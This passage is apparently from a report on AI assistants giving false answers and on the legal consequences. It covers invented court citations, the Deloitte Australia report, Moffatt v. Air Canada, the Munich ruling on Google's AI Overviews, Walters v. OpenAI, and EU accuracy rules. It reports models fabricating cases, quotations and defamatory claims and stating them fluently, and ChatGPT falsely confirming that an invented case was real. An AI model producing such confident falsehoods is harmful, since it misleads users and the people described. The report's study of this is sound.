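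Comparisons within one audit are safer than comparisons between audits, because the questions and standards are the same. The EBU's results are good evidence that Gemini had a particular problem with sources in mid-2025, and Saturn's results are good evidence that paid models did better than free ones. A shop can't learn from either study how often its own assistant will misstate the returns policy. To find out, it has to write down what counts as an error, ask the assistant each of its customers' questions several times, and have people who know the policy mark the answers.

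### Invented citations in professional work

Invented citations have become common in court filings, even though lawyers are trained to check their sources. In the first well-known case, Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for relying on nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these decisions was real, and the answer was yes. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

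Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it listed more than 500. Most entries involve fictitious decisions, but some involve real decisions that were misquoted or misrepresented. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves.

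This method misses every invented citation that nobody noticed, and every one that a judge ignored or dealt with informally, so the true number must be higher. The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Some of the growth in the count may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

A citation to a case that doesn't exist is one of the easiest errors for software to catch, since it only has to look the case up. A false summary of a real case is much harder to detect, and the specialised legal research tools discussed earlier made this error too.

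In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte Australia that cited publications that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. The report, which cost the government about A$440,000, was on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

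That reply is a partial defence, because conclusions can be sound even if the references are bad. But a government buys such a report partly so that others can check the reasoning, and invented references make that impossible. The department dealt with Deloitte, not with the company that made the model, so Deloitte was responsible for correcting the report and paying the refund.

### Why users miss errors

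Users who don't already know the answer have to judge it by other signs. Hesitant, vague or clumsy writing can suggest that a person is unsure. A model's wording is a much weaker sign of uncertainty, because the model can state an invented return limit as smoothly as a real one. Saturn found that wrong financial answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as correct ones.

The EBU's journalists noticed the same thing in news answers. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that no astronauts had been stuck there and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The two had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A user who was unsure of the facts might well have believed Gemini's answer.

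Assistants also decline fewer questions than they used to, so users are less often prompted to look elsewhere. In the EBU's full data set, assistants refused 17 of the 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. In NewsGuard's tests, which the EBU cites, the refusal rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, after chatbots had gained live web search.

In a BBC survey published alongside the audit, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Citations could correct some of this trust, but only if people follow them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Even for these users, a claim is hard to check if the link leads to a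 long page or to one that does not contain the claim.

Users who don't check an assistant's answers aren't necessarily careless, since checking every answer would use up most of the time the assistant saves. Operators therefore can't count on customers to catch errors. Several companies have argued in court that the customer or reader should have checked, and judges have disagreed about whether that is a defence.

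### A chatbot's promise about air fares

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral in November 2022 and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt paid the full price and applied within the 90 days, but did not receive the reduction.

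Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (February 2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed in such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and was negligent in making it. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

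Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have followed the link, because the airline had not explained why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including C$651 in damages.

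A customer must have lost something by believing the answer. Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer on day 20 that he has 60 days to return his headphones. He waits until day 40, and the shop refuses. He could still have returned them on day 20, so the false answer cost him the price of the headphones. A customer who first asks on day 40 is in a weaker position because he was already too late, though he might still have other rights under consumer law.

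The decision has limited authority because it does not bind other courts and Air Canada presented little evidence. The tribunal also did not find out how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may well have been an older system with scripted answers. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology. If anything, a company that knows its chatbot sometimes invents things will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

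The shop could try to recover its losses from the model's developer. But developers' standard terms generally disclaim any guarantee of accuracy, so the shop would probably have to bear the losses itself unless it had negotiated a better contract.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Moffatt had dealt directly with the airline, whereas a regional court in Munich had to decide whether a search company is responsible to people whom its summaries describe falsely. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews for searches about a German publishing group described it as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies that trap people in subscriptions. The German book trade association confirmed in an affidavit that no such connection existed.

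On 28 May 2026, the court issued an interim injunction (case 26 O 869/26) that prohibits Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land, an online marketing news site, has described the written judgment in detail.

German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, which are liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court gave three reasons for treating AI Overviews as Google's own statements instead. First, the overviews summarised the results in their own words and structure, with an opening "Yes" and headings that none of the sources had used. Second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and the first page they cited did not mention the publishers. Third, the victims would otherwise have had no effective remedy, because they could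 not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims.

The second reason makes grounding failures directly important in law. If a summary only restates its sources, a search company can at least argue that it is passing on someone else's statement. It loses that argument once the model adds a claim that isn't in them. The court also thought Google could check its overviews against the linked pages without contacting their authors. Researchers have automated this kind of check, but the automated checks make many mistakes.

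The court rejected Google's defence that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. Under German press law, casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and the person who made it is not excused because readers could disprove it by further research. The overviews carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google itself had emphasised if users had to check every link.

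Google also relied on two earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The first, from 2018, held that search engines have no general duty to check pages, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court found that this did not apply to AI Overviews, because ordinary links already make the internet usable. The second, from 2013, concerned the search terms that Google suggests as people type. The court distinguished a suggested question from a finished answer. Finally, Google argued that an update had since removed the texts. The court rejected this argument because the company had given no binding promise and the system could produce similar texts again.

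The publishers lost on two of the claims they objected to. They failed to disprove the first, that they worked with a debt collection agency, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The second did not appear in either overview, and readers could at most have inferred it. The court also left open whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained. The publishers had notified Google on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February.

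The ruling could still be appealed when PPC Land described the written reasons. Under German procedure, an appeal against an interim injunction can go no further than the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question in another case. One is already available, as Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, because the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. A Hamburg court had applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had made up in September 2025. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview was not false.

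Vetrugno concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for the system's output. German courts seem to be heading that way, but the Munich ruling is preliminary and concerns a company that both built the model and published the answers. A shop that rents a model has less control over the system, but it still chooses to put the answers on its website, and the Canadian tribunal considered that enough for liability.

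### A defamation claim that failed in Georgia

An American court reached the opposite result a year earlier. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun rights group's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation. In Walters v. OpenAI (May 2025), a state court in Georgia dismissed his claim without a trial.

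The first of the court's several independent reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT website warned about false output, and ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it could not open the link he had given it. Riehl also had a copy of the real lawsuit. He soon established that the answer was wrong and never published it.

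Second, Walters had not shown fault. The court did not accept that OpenAI was negligent merely for releasing a model it knew could make mistakes, and noted the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. It also treated Walters as a public figure, who must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

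| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Munich, 26 O 869/26 | Walters v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The user | The subject of the answer | The subject of the answer |
| Did anyone believe it? | Yes, and lost money | Casual readers could | The only known reader did not |
| Warning about errors | None that the tribunal relied on | None in the overview | Several |
| What the claimant wanted | Damages | An order to stop | Damages |
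| Who won | The user | Mostly the publishers | The company |

The outcomes differ partly because Riehl checked the answer and was not misled, whereas anyone who searched for the publishers could see Google's overviews. The law also differs. A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding it at fault, but an American defamation claim for damages requires fault. A US court might therefore decide differently if many people had read and believed a false answer about a private person and the company had ignored a complaint.

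The cases conflict on the value of warnings. In Georgia, a general warning helped show that a reader should not take the answer literally. The Munich court pointed out that the overview had no warning, but its remarks about casual readers and the purpose of the feature suggest that a small notice would not have protected Google from liability. A shop would be unwise to rely on a warning, because it invites customers to use the assistant so that they need not read the policy, and a line below the chat telling them to check everything contradicts that.

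### Accuracy duties in EU law

None of these rulings imposes a general duty on companies to make their models' answers accurate. EU data protection law comes closest, but it covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purpose they use it for. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. Companies that violate these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

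In the shop's case, these rules cover a false purchase date in a customer's record but not a false return limit, because a return limit is not information about a person.

The right to correction is hard to apply to a language model because its weights contain no separate record for each person that an engineer could edit. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over this problem. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in a way that would also suppress other information about him.

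The second, more serious complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The story was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of children. Later versions of ChatGPT searched the web for him and stopped repeating the story. noyb argued that this was not enough, since the false information might still be in the model, and that a disclaimer does not free a company from its duty of accuracy. It asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

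European data protection authorities have accepted part of this argument. In May 2024, their joint task force on ChatGPT found that warnings about unreliable output help with transparency but do not satisfy the accuracy requirement. Users are likely to take answers about people as factual, whether or not they are accurate. Two months later, Hamburg's authority argued that a model does not itself store personal data. On that view, people can demand corrections to the output of a company's system but not to the model's weights. An output filter might then be enough, though it would have to catch the false claim in every wording.

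The EU's AI Act explicitly requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it. The requirement was originally due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. For an ordinary customer service assistant, which is not high-risk, the Act mainly requires making clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

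The Act also gives little direct help to a person harmed by a false answer, who, as the Munich court noted, can only complain to the authorities that supervise the market. The court used the Act's definition of a provider to explain why Google was responsible for the overviews, but it based the injunction on German civil law.

New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A patient harmed because a clinic's assistant stated the wrong dose might be able to claim under these rules, if courts accept that a false answer makes the software defective. The customer with the headphones, whose loss was purely financial, would have to rely on the shop's duties under consumer and contract law.
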